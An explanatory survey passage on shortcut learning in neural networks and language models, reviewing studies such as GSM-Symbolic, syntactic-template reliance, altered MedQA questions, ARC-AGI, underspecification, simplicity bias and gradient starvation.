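The best-known test of this kind is based on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 new versions of each. They also made a harder set, with two extra conditions per question, and a set that adds an irrelevant detail to each question. The table shows results for six of the 25 models they tested.

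| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

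Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were matching questions to solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The column with two extra conditions is weak evidence for this, because any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on longer problems. The evidence for their view comes mainly from the other two changes.

With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than on the original questions, but most of the drops were small. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised two objections to this result in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). The first is that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model has probability $p$ of getting each question right, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

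$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

For Phi-3.5-mini, which got 88 of the original questions right, the standard deviation is about 3.2 percentage points. Its score on the new versions was 5.9 points lower, a drop of less than two standard deviations. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact and tested only whether the 50 new scores differed from it. They concede in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, though they don't accept those assumptions.

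The other objection is that the new questions used bigger numbers. One original question is about 62 toys, but the template based on it only allows totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, then estimated how often each would get all three sums in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's whole drop on the benchmark. For Llama-3-8B, the two estimates differed by only 0.8 points.

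That was a single template. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original models and compared the numbers in all the questions. Those in the new versions were larger overall. The researchers then fitted this model to each language model's answers:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + \beta_2 \gamma + u_t$$

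Here $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, and $u_t$ is the difficulty of template $t$. $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, so it rises by 1 when one of them becomes ten times larger. If $\beta_1$ is still clearly negative with $\gamma$ in the equation, larger numbers can't fully explain the drop.

Without $\gamma$, the change in accuracy was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. With $\gamma$ included, it remained significant for 4 of those. The remaining drops seemed to have different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that it had trouble calculating. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the best explanation Długosz and colleagues found was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

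The other twelve models may also have been affected, because a test based on 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. All the models answered the same questions, and larger numbers would have made those questions harder for every model, so the drop in nearly all their scores is weaker evidence than it seems. The 20 models are also small and old by current standards. Among the larger models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, GPT-4o's score was almost unchanged, and o1-mini's rose slightly.

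### Irrelevant details

The drops of 19 to 67 points in the last column of the table are too large to be statistical noise. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Giving the models worked examples didn't reliably solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed them eight solved versions of the same question that differed only in the numbers and the irrelevant detail. Some of the weaker models improved a lot, but several of the stronger ones hardly did.

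*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation: many of the details aren't clearly irrelevant. If a question mentions that some kiwis are small, a reader may think those shouldn't be counted. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released these questions, so the post describes a new set in the same style. Claude Opus 4.6 added a detail to each of 945 questions, and GPT-5.5 judged the detail truly irrelevant in only 117 of them.

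On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models did in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed, they lost 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The smaller loss came from the choice of questions rather than from newer models, since GPT-4o was the same version that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used.

But GPT-5.5, which made that choice, is itself a language model. If language models tend to misread the same details, it probably removed the questions that mislead them. The result was the same when a second model chose the questions by a looser standard and kept 36% of them, but this check has the same weakness. Testing people on the questions would better show which ones are ambiguous.

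Some of the original mistakes are hard to explain as reasonable readings of the question. One question lists the prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks how much Liam should pay now. The correct answer is \$291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered \$261.90. Ambiguity probably explains a large part of the drop, but models from 2024 also sometimes used a number simply because it appeared in the question.

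### Sentence structure as a clue

A model can also associate a sentence's grammatical structure with a subject. If most geography questions in its training data share a structure, it might learn to give a geographical answer whenever it sees that structure. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They replaced every word except "Paris" in "Where is Paris located?" with an unrelated word of the same grammatical type, and a model still answered "France" to the resulting question, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

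To find out how a model acquires such a habit, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of openly published language models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for instance, took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The researchers then changed the sentences in various ways and tested whether the models could still complete the facts.

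| Size of model (parameters) | Same pattern | Pattern from another subject | Same pattern, opposite meaning | Same pattern, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

Reversing the meaning of the sentence barely affected the answers, while borrowing a pattern from another subject cut accuracy by about half. Larger models handled borrowed patterns no better than smaller ones, but they handled ordinary rewording better, with accuracy rising from 53% in the smallest model to 84% in the largest. The models usually failed when given random words, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical of the experiment's results.

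The training data made this result almost inevitable, as the stars-and-moons pictures did. Pattern and subject always went together, and the sentences were deliberately vague. The answer to "has a fundamental association with" could be a country, a mayor or a river, so the pattern was a sensible clue to which fact was wanted. The experiment shows that a pretrained model with billions of parameters will readily learn this shortcut if it works on the training data, but not how often it works on ordinary training data.

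Shaib and colleagues tested models on tasks from FlanV2, a training collection that puts examples into fixed templates. One task is to decide whether a short message is positive or negative. They replaced words with synonyms in templates that were familiar to the model and in templates that were not, then compared its accuracy on the two groups. OLMo-2-7B, which had been trained on this collection, scored 85% on the familiar group and 48% on the unfamiliar one. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

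These gaps are difficult to interpret because of how the researchers defined familiarity. They counted a template as familiar for a given message if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. A template that confuses a model, for whatever reason, will probably still confuse it after a word or two has changed. Some gap would therefore appear even in a model that didn't associate sentence structure with subject. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, since nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

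Dependence on familiar patterns could still matter in practice. In another experiment, rephrasing harmful requests with sentence patterns from unrelated tasks sometimes changed whether a model refused them.

### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. The patient and the diagnosis were unchanged, so the researchers expected a model that reasoned through the case to do equally well.

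All six models did worse. The two reasoning models in the group, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) lost between 26 and 37 points. The study was small, and DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 19 points. Chance does not plausibly explain the larger drops.

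Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as reliance on familiar answer patterns. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which GPT-5's accuracy without the image depended on having the usual wrong options. But the alteration also makes the questions harder. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the model only has to judge which option is best. When the right answer is "None of the other answers", it has to decide that every other option is wrong, which takes more exact knowledge. A student might know that reassuring a patient is better than ordering a scan without being sure that the scan would be a mistake.

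No doctors took the altered test, so we cannot tell how much of the drop comes from this extra difficulty. It is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because o3-mini started with a higher score than DeepSeek-R1 and lost nearly twice as much. The scores of the two models trained to reason at length before answering fell less than the others', but two models from different companies are too few to show that the reasoning was the cause.

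### Puzzles designed to be new

The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests from puzzles that are meant to be new to everyone, rather than from altered versions of familiar problems. In *ARC-AGI-1* and *ARC-AGI-2*, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. A hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver works out the rule from these examples and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to another puzzle helps little.

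*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score on the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark in May 2025 was 3.0%, by OpenAI's o3, which had scored 53.0% on the first version. The winning entry in a 2024 contest scored 56.0% on the first version and 2.5% on the second. The paper treats any score below 5% as noise. So the methods that worked on the first version failed on puzzles in the same format, although at least two people had solved each puzzle used in the evaluation. By July 2026, the best score on the second version had risen to 92.5%.

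The puzzles in *ARC-AGI-3* are small interactive environments, like video games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach that goal over several levels. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for hundreds of previously unseen environments.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring method that compares the number of moves a system takes to complete each level with a baseline set by human players. The overall score is a weighted average of the level scores. A system could therefore score 60% by finishing every level with too many moves, or by finishing only some levels efficiently. Because the method counts only moves, a system that tries every button at random scores badly, but one that does a lot of computation between moves isn't penalised.

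When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models. The difference suggests that many of the remaining mistakes came from losing track of earlier moves rather than failing to work out the rules.

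These gains are hard to explain by contamination in the narrow sense of training on the test puzzles, because the foundation keeps the puzzles used for scoring off the public web. But it also publishes practice puzzles, and a developer can write or generate many more in the same style. A model trained on these could learn which kinds of rule tend to come up and how to search through them, so the test puzzles would be of a familiar kind even though the model had never seen them. Developers rarely disclose how much they train on such puzzles.

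Scores were close to zero when each of the two new versions appeared and rose quickly once developers could prepare for it. Such training could explain this pattern, but so could models getting better at reasoning in general over the same months. Testing current models on unannounced puzzles in a format that no developer has seen could separate the two explanations. The first scores on *ARC-AGI-3* came from conditions close to these, and they were very low, but models have improved a lot since then.

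Even if developers did train on similar puzzles, the high scores count against the strongest version of the pattern-matching view. Each puzzle in *ARC-AGI-2* has a rule that the solver must work out from a few examples, so a model that could only repeat stored answers would fail nearly all of them. A learned method for finding rules is much more general than a link between the word "not" and the right answer, though it may still fail on rules unlike those in the training data.

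Success on new puzzles also doesn't guarantee success on altered familiar ones, because a model could be good at finding new rules and still apply an old one where it doesn't belong. A new grid puzzle has no well-known wrong answer to avoid. In base 9, however, a model has to avoid an answer that would be right in almost any other context, and in the altered medical questions it has to reject options that look like the usual answers.

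## Why does training settle on a shortcut?

Tests on trained networks show which cues they rely on, but not why the networks learned to use them. In the cow example, the background was the more accurate cue. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and mention a real case, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, in which case the most accurate network on those photographs would have to use the ink.

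D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way often have different faults, which suggests that not every failure is structural.

### Equally good networks that fail differently

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same held-out accuracy. We can't use that accuracy to choose between them, so which network we get depends on arbitrary details such as the random numbers that set the starting parameters.

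Other kinds of model have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days. Infections initially grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. The rate is 0.2 per day with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and also with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and 4.5% with the second. Someone fitting the model to the first few weeks of data could get either answer, depending on the values of $\beta$ and $D$ the fitting started from.

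They looked for the same thing in image classifiers by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images, 30 times. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
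| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| *ObjectNet* | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a run's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones.

Underspecification explains why runs differ, but the differences are small compared with the drop in accuracy. Every ResNet-50 run lost more than 40 points on pixelated images, while the standard deviation between runs was 2.4 points. An arbitrary choice between equally good rules can't explain a loss that all the runs share. Pixelated images may be harder under any rule, or something may push every run towards similar rules.

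The spread was much wider when D'Amour and colleagues measured reliance on one shortcut, gender stereotypes. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. Then they checked whether the models scored "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model that doesn't rely on gender stereotypes should show no difference. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All the models did about equally well on the benchmark, so, as with the hundred BERT runs on HANS, the benchmark score didn't show how much each run relied on the shortcut.

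### The shortest rule that fits

When several rules fit the data, a common suggestion is to prefer the simplest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, show how this can go wrong. They consider an idealised learner that looks at every rule agreeing with the training answers and picks the one with the shortest description:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f \,:\, f = f^* \text{ on the training inputs}} |f|$$

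Here $f^*$ is the intended rule and $|f|$ is the number of bits needed to write rule $f$ down. On new examples from the same source, this is an excellent way to learn. With $n$ training examples, the chosen rule's error rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{|\hat{f}|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound on the error rate is about 0.7% for a 1,000-bit rule and less than 0.1% for a 100-bit rule.

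The guarantee covers only the training source, and it holds for a shortcut as well as for the intended rule. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on the training inputs and has a shorter description. Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training set contains every string of up to four symbols. Only two of those strings qualify, 01 and 0011. A rule that accepts only these two can have a shorter description than one that counts and compares, so the learner may choose it and then wrongly reject 000111.

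Unlimited computation would not fix this, because the definition puts no limit on how long the learner may search or how long a rule may take to run. More computing power would make a learner more certain to find the shortest rule, which here is the wrong one. Yang and colleagues don't make this point, but it follows from their definition.

More varied training data could prevent the shortcut. If the training strings have up to $2k$ symbols, $k$ of them fit the rule, and writing those out takes $k(k+1)$ symbols. Suppose the general rule takes 200 bits and each listed symbol takes one. Listing the strings takes fewer bits up to $k = 13$, where it takes 182, but at $k = 14$ it takes 210, so the general rule is shorter.

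A rule with a short description can also require a long computation. In another of their examples, the intended rule is that two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a loop, and the shortcut is that the two points are connected at all. Connection is easy to define, but checking it on a large network of points can take many steps. So a learner that prefers short descriptions won't necessarily learn a shallow routine.

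Real training does not search for the shortest description, and a rule's length depends on the language used to write it. To find out which rules neural networks tend to learn, researchers have to train them on data that more than one rule fits.

### Simple features crowd out complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made each image by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Every image in one category had a 0 above a car, and every image in the other had a 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to tell the categories apart. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, and the digits are even easier to classify.

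Researchers trained four standard image networks on pictures that each combined a photograph with a digit. Replacing the photograph in a test image with a random one from either category changed neither the networks' answers nor their confidence. Replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance.

Ignoring the photographs would be reasonable here, since the digits were the more reliable cue. In a second experiment, the simplest cue was less reliable than the others. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on the first number gave the right answer 95% of the time, with high values in one category and low values in the other. Each of the other 49 numbers gave the right answer every time, but reading it took six cut-offs, because its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the two categories. Shah and colleagues count a feature as simpler when its best boundary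 needs fewer straight pieces, so the first number was the simplest.

The networks used only that number and scored about 95% on new examples. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the other 49 numbers, accuracy stayed the same. When they removed the first number and trained again with the same amount of data, the networks reached 100%. So these networks, which had only one or two hidden layers, could learn the better rule from that much data. With the first number present, trying different learning rates and other training settings didn't help.

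The networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, although the simple feature is right only 95% of the time. They must have fitted most of the exceptions, and since this didn't help on new examples, they had probably memorised them. Memorising a few per cent of the examples was apparently easier than learning a rule that covered every example.

This is strong evidence of simplicity bias, but it comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that researchers had shown the extreme form of the bias on partly synthetic datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. With photographs of cows, for example, no one can count the straight pieces needed to classify by grass and compare that with the number needed to classify by the cow's shape. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the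 misleading features in real data are simple.

### Features that are easier to extract

A feature can be easy to use for reasons other than a simple boundary. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

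Researchers generated data from two hidden features and mixed both into a list of 100 numbers. The core feature indicated the correct class 90% of the time. They varied how often the second feature was correct and multiplied its signal by different amounts to make it more available. Because the two features carried partly separate information, even an ideal classifier would sometimes use both, so they measured how much more a network relied on the second feature than the ideal classifier did.

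Hermann and colleagues found that when two features were each right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. When its signal was 64 times as strong as the other's, networks relied on it too much even if it was right only 85% of the time. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one nonlinear hidden layer produced it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of very wide two-layer networks, that the bias is absent in linear networks and present in those using ReLU, the most common nonlinear function.

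Deeper networks were more biased toward the available feature. If networks chose that feature because they had too few steps to use the other one, we would expect depth to reduce the bias. But in this experiment both features were equally simple to read once extracted, so using either one didn't require extra layers. The result doesn't show how depth would affect learning a rule that needs many steps.

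In photographs, a feature's availability plausibly depends on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on whichever shape covered more of the picture, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. Grass usually covers more of a photograph than the cow does. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds, though a real background differs from a cow in many ways besides size.

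### Gradient starvation

These experiments show that networks come to rely on easy features, but not how those features impede the learning of others. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) propose a mechanism in *Gradient Starvation*. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how features that appear in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones.

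The mechanism is easiest to see in logistic regression, which is a network with no hidden layers. Each example has features $x_j$ and a label $y$ that is either 1 or −1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. The margin is $m = y\sum_j w_j x_j$, which is positive when the model is right and large when it is confidently right. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and training changes each weight in proportion to

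$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial w_j}\log(1+e^{-m}) = \frac{y\,x_j}{1+e^{m}}$$

The denominator is the same for every feature because it depends only on how well the model already does on the example, regardless of which feature is responsible.

Suppose one feature is easy to learn, perhaps because its values are large, so its weight grows first. At the start, $m = 0$ and the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is 0.5. Once the easy feature has raised $m$ to 5, the factor is 0.0067. The model now gets the examples right, so they barely change its weights. The weight on a second, equally informative feature grows about 75 times more slowly than it would have at the start.

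Exceptions alter this a great deal. Say the easy feature is right in only 95% of examples, and both features take the values 1 and −1. A model using the easy feature alone stops raising its weight when the push from the examples it gets right balances the push from the exceptions, which happens at $e^m = 19$, or a margin of about 2.9. The factor is then 0.05 for each ordinary example but 0.95 for each exception. A second feature that is right every time receives an average push of

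$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

This is about a fifth of its starting speed, compared with one seventy-fifth in the earlier case. Half of the push comes from 5% of the examples.

The same arithmetic may help explain why Tu and colleagues' language models needed a small number of counterexamples to do well on HANS. A few exceptions can provide much of the signal for a better rule, but only while the model gets them wrong. If a large network memorises the exceptions, their factor also falls towards zero, which could be what happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 50 numbers.

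Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks with two features. In their terms, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They show that the stronger feature starves the weaker one whenever training links the two. They also demonstrate the effect on two curved clusters of points in a plane. When the clusters overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When they moved the clusters just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to the points.

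Adding a penalty on large outputs brought back the curved boundary, but longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard ways of discouraging overfitting did not. Ordinary training keeps rewarding a network for becoming more confident. The penalty limits how far one feature can raise that confidence, so the network can also learn the other. This supports the proposed mechanism, because the penalty acts on confidence without changing the data or the architecture.

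Gradient starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features protects a network from overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable on new data.

### When the intended feature is already perfect

The first section did not explain why networks sometimes rely on the background even when the intended feature predicts every label and neither cue is easier to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur gave two explanations in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

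Suppose a network learns to recognize cows from two cues, shape and background, each taking the value 1 or −1. The shape cue is always right, and the background cue is right 95% of the time. At the start of training, the shape weight grows at a rate of 0.5 and the background weight grows almost as fast, at $0.5 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 0.45$. Training increases both weights, not just the weight on the perfect cue, because relying on either cue reduces the loss.

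The shape weight then keeps growing, while the background weight levels off near $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 19$, or about 1.5. The shape eventually influences the output more than the background does, but its weight grows very slowly. Doubling it from 3 to 6 takes about 20 times as long as the training needed to reach 3.

This does no harm on clear pictures, because the shape weight of 3 exceeds the background weight of 1.5. But if the cow is half-hidden and its shape signal is only 0.4 instead of 1, the shape contributes 1.2, the beach contributes 1.5 in the other direction, and the model gets the cow wrong. Once the shape weight reaches 6, the shape contributes 2.4 and the model is right again. More training would therefore help here, unlike in the shortest-rule example, but a developer watching the held-out score would see little reason to continue.

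The other explanation, for networks with enough parameters to memorise examples, is that training tends to find solutions with small weights. Separating thousands of varied animals by shape alone can take larger weights than separating most of them by background and memorising the exceptions.

Models can learn shortcuts even when their inputs have clean, separate features. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025), the inputs represented each component of a scene separately, such as its shape and its colour. Models still developed a bias towards shortcuts when the training data contained only some combinations of these components.

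### Training on the worst group

If these explanations are right, changing what training rewards should change the rule a network learns. Researchers often test this on Waterbirds, the dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water. Its images form four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background. The group on which a network is least accurate is usually one of the two unusual pairings, waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

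Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, makes the worst group the target of training. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020). Instead of the lowest average loss, Group DRO looks for

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \hat{R}_g(f)$$

where $\hat{R}_g(f)$ is the average loss on group $g$. In the cow example, this reverses the choice. The background rule has the lower average error, but in the worst group it is always wrong, while the shape rule is wrong only 10% of the time. Group DRO therefore prefers the shape, although the pictures and the network are the same as before.

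This method works only if someone has recorded the background of every training picture. It can also fail in a large network that memorises its training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and the method has almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that they had to restrain the network's fit to the training data for the method to help much.

Training a network to do better on its worst-performing group doesn't remove every difference between groups. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can do worse on one group than another even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for them to learn.

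When Group DRO succeeds, the architecture must be able to compute something close to the intended rule, so the original network can't have failed because it had too few steps per answer. But because Group DRO retrains the whole network, its success doesn't show whether the original network had failed to learn what a waterbird looks like, or had learned it and given it too little weight.

### Missing or merely unused?

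Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated these possibilities in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took an ordinarily trained image classifier, kept its earlier layers fixed, and retrained only the last layer on a small set of pictures in which the background no longer predicted the bird. This recovered much of the lost worst-group accuracy. The last layer usually just weights the features that the earlier layers extract. It can't create features they don't supply, so the network must already have been extracting information about the birds.

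Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) report error rates for a similar comparison in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They trained one copy of each network on Waterbirds pictures with random backgrounds, and another on pictures where 127 of every 128 backgrounds matched the bird. They then tested both copies on pictures with random backgrounds. ResNet-18's error rate was 2.1% after training on random backgrounds and 18.2% after training on mostly matching ones.

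They then divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on pictures with matching backgrounds and the rest on pictures with random ones. The table shows how much of the extra error disappeared when only the last layer, or only the last two blocks, learned from random backgrounds.

| Network | Extra error from matching backgrounds | Removed by the last layer | Removed by the last two blocks |
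|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 17.9 points | 69% | 92% |
| ResNet-18 | 16.1 points | 67% | 96% |
| VGG-11 | 22.8 points | 67% | 97% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.1 points | 80% | 96% |

Most of the information about the birds was therefore present just before the last layer, and nearly all of it was present one block earlier. Some was lost between those two points, so the failure was mostly, but not entirely, due to the last layer not using information that reached it.

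The reverse experiment shows that the last layer relies on the shortcut only if the earlier layers make the background easy to use. When the earlier blocks learned from random backgrounds and only the last layer learned from matching ones, the extra error was less than 1% of the original amount. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that no single layer holds the shortcut. Early and middle layers mostly encode the misleading feature, and later ones mostly neglect the intended one.

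All the networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many birds, so the networks may have learned the bird features there rather than from Waterbirds. The figures are also average error rates, not worst-group error rates.

Trained networks sometimes lack useful features. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained many networks on one set of categories, then kept their features fixed and trained a new last layer to recognise categories the networks had never seen. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original categories differed markedly on the new ones. Since each network got a new last layer, the differences must have come from the features. The networks that did worse on the new categories had compressed each original category into fewer dimensions, which suggests that they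 had discarded detail they didn't need for the original task.

Shah and colleagues' car and truck pictures could be examples of either kind. Their test showed that the photograph had no effect on the networks' answers, but an earlier layer might still have distinguished cars from trucks.

### What the successful methods are told

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require someone to know the shortcut in advance, or at least to have pictures in which it doesn't work. Many other methods are meant to work without either. They train a network on data from several sources, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons, to find rules that hold in all of them, since those rules might also hold in a new source.

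Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare such methods fairly (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They tested every method on the same datasets, put the same effort into choosing each one's settings, and included ordinary training on the pooled data for comparison. The specialised methods rarely beat ordinary training. Some of the improvements reported earlier had apparently come from tuning the new method more carefully than the old one.

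The scores are accuracies of whole networks, so they don't show whether the networks lacked the intended features or had them and didn't use them. They do fit the argument about underspecification. A new training objective can favor a general rule over a shortcut only if the data distinguish the two, and the data don't if the shortcut works in every training source. If cows stand on grass in the photographs, the sketches and the cartoons, a search for features common to all three will find the grass as well as the cow.

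## Do larger models and longer training replace shortcuts with general rules?

A network may rely on a shortcut because it has not trained for long enough. Gwern Branwen makes this argument in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. The essay treats a large network as a collection of many sub-models. Those that memorise examples or use superficial features are the quickest to learn, so a network will rely on them if its training stops early. More abstract sub-models replace them only if the model, the data and the computation are large and varied enough.

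The order in which a network learns regularities follows from how much each one lowers the loss. Suppose a language model predicts text one character at a time. With no knowledge, it needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is and where spaces fall brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning vocabulary brings it down to 3 or 4. Knowing whether to call Janelle "he" or "she" lowers it by less than 0.02 bits, because such choices are rare. The model therefore learns common, superficial regularities first, and its loss can fall further only if it learns harder ones.

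This argument works only if the shallow rule makes mistakes on the training data that a better rule would avoid. The background rule for cows makes fewer mistakes than the shape rule, so further training doesn't push the network to switch. Branwen also raises a separate doubt, that a model might use all its capacity to absorb more surface detail and never learn the abstract rules.

The hypothesis combines three ways of increasing training compute: enlarging the network, repeating the same examples and adding new ones, which may or may not be more varied. Branwen suggests that GPT-2 was too small, or hadn't trained for long enough on enough data. GPT-3 was both larger than GPT-2 and trained on more text, so comparing them can't show which change mattered. Experiments that make one of these changes at a time are more informative.

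### Longer training on the same examples

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 70 + 60 is 17. The model was trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested on the rest.

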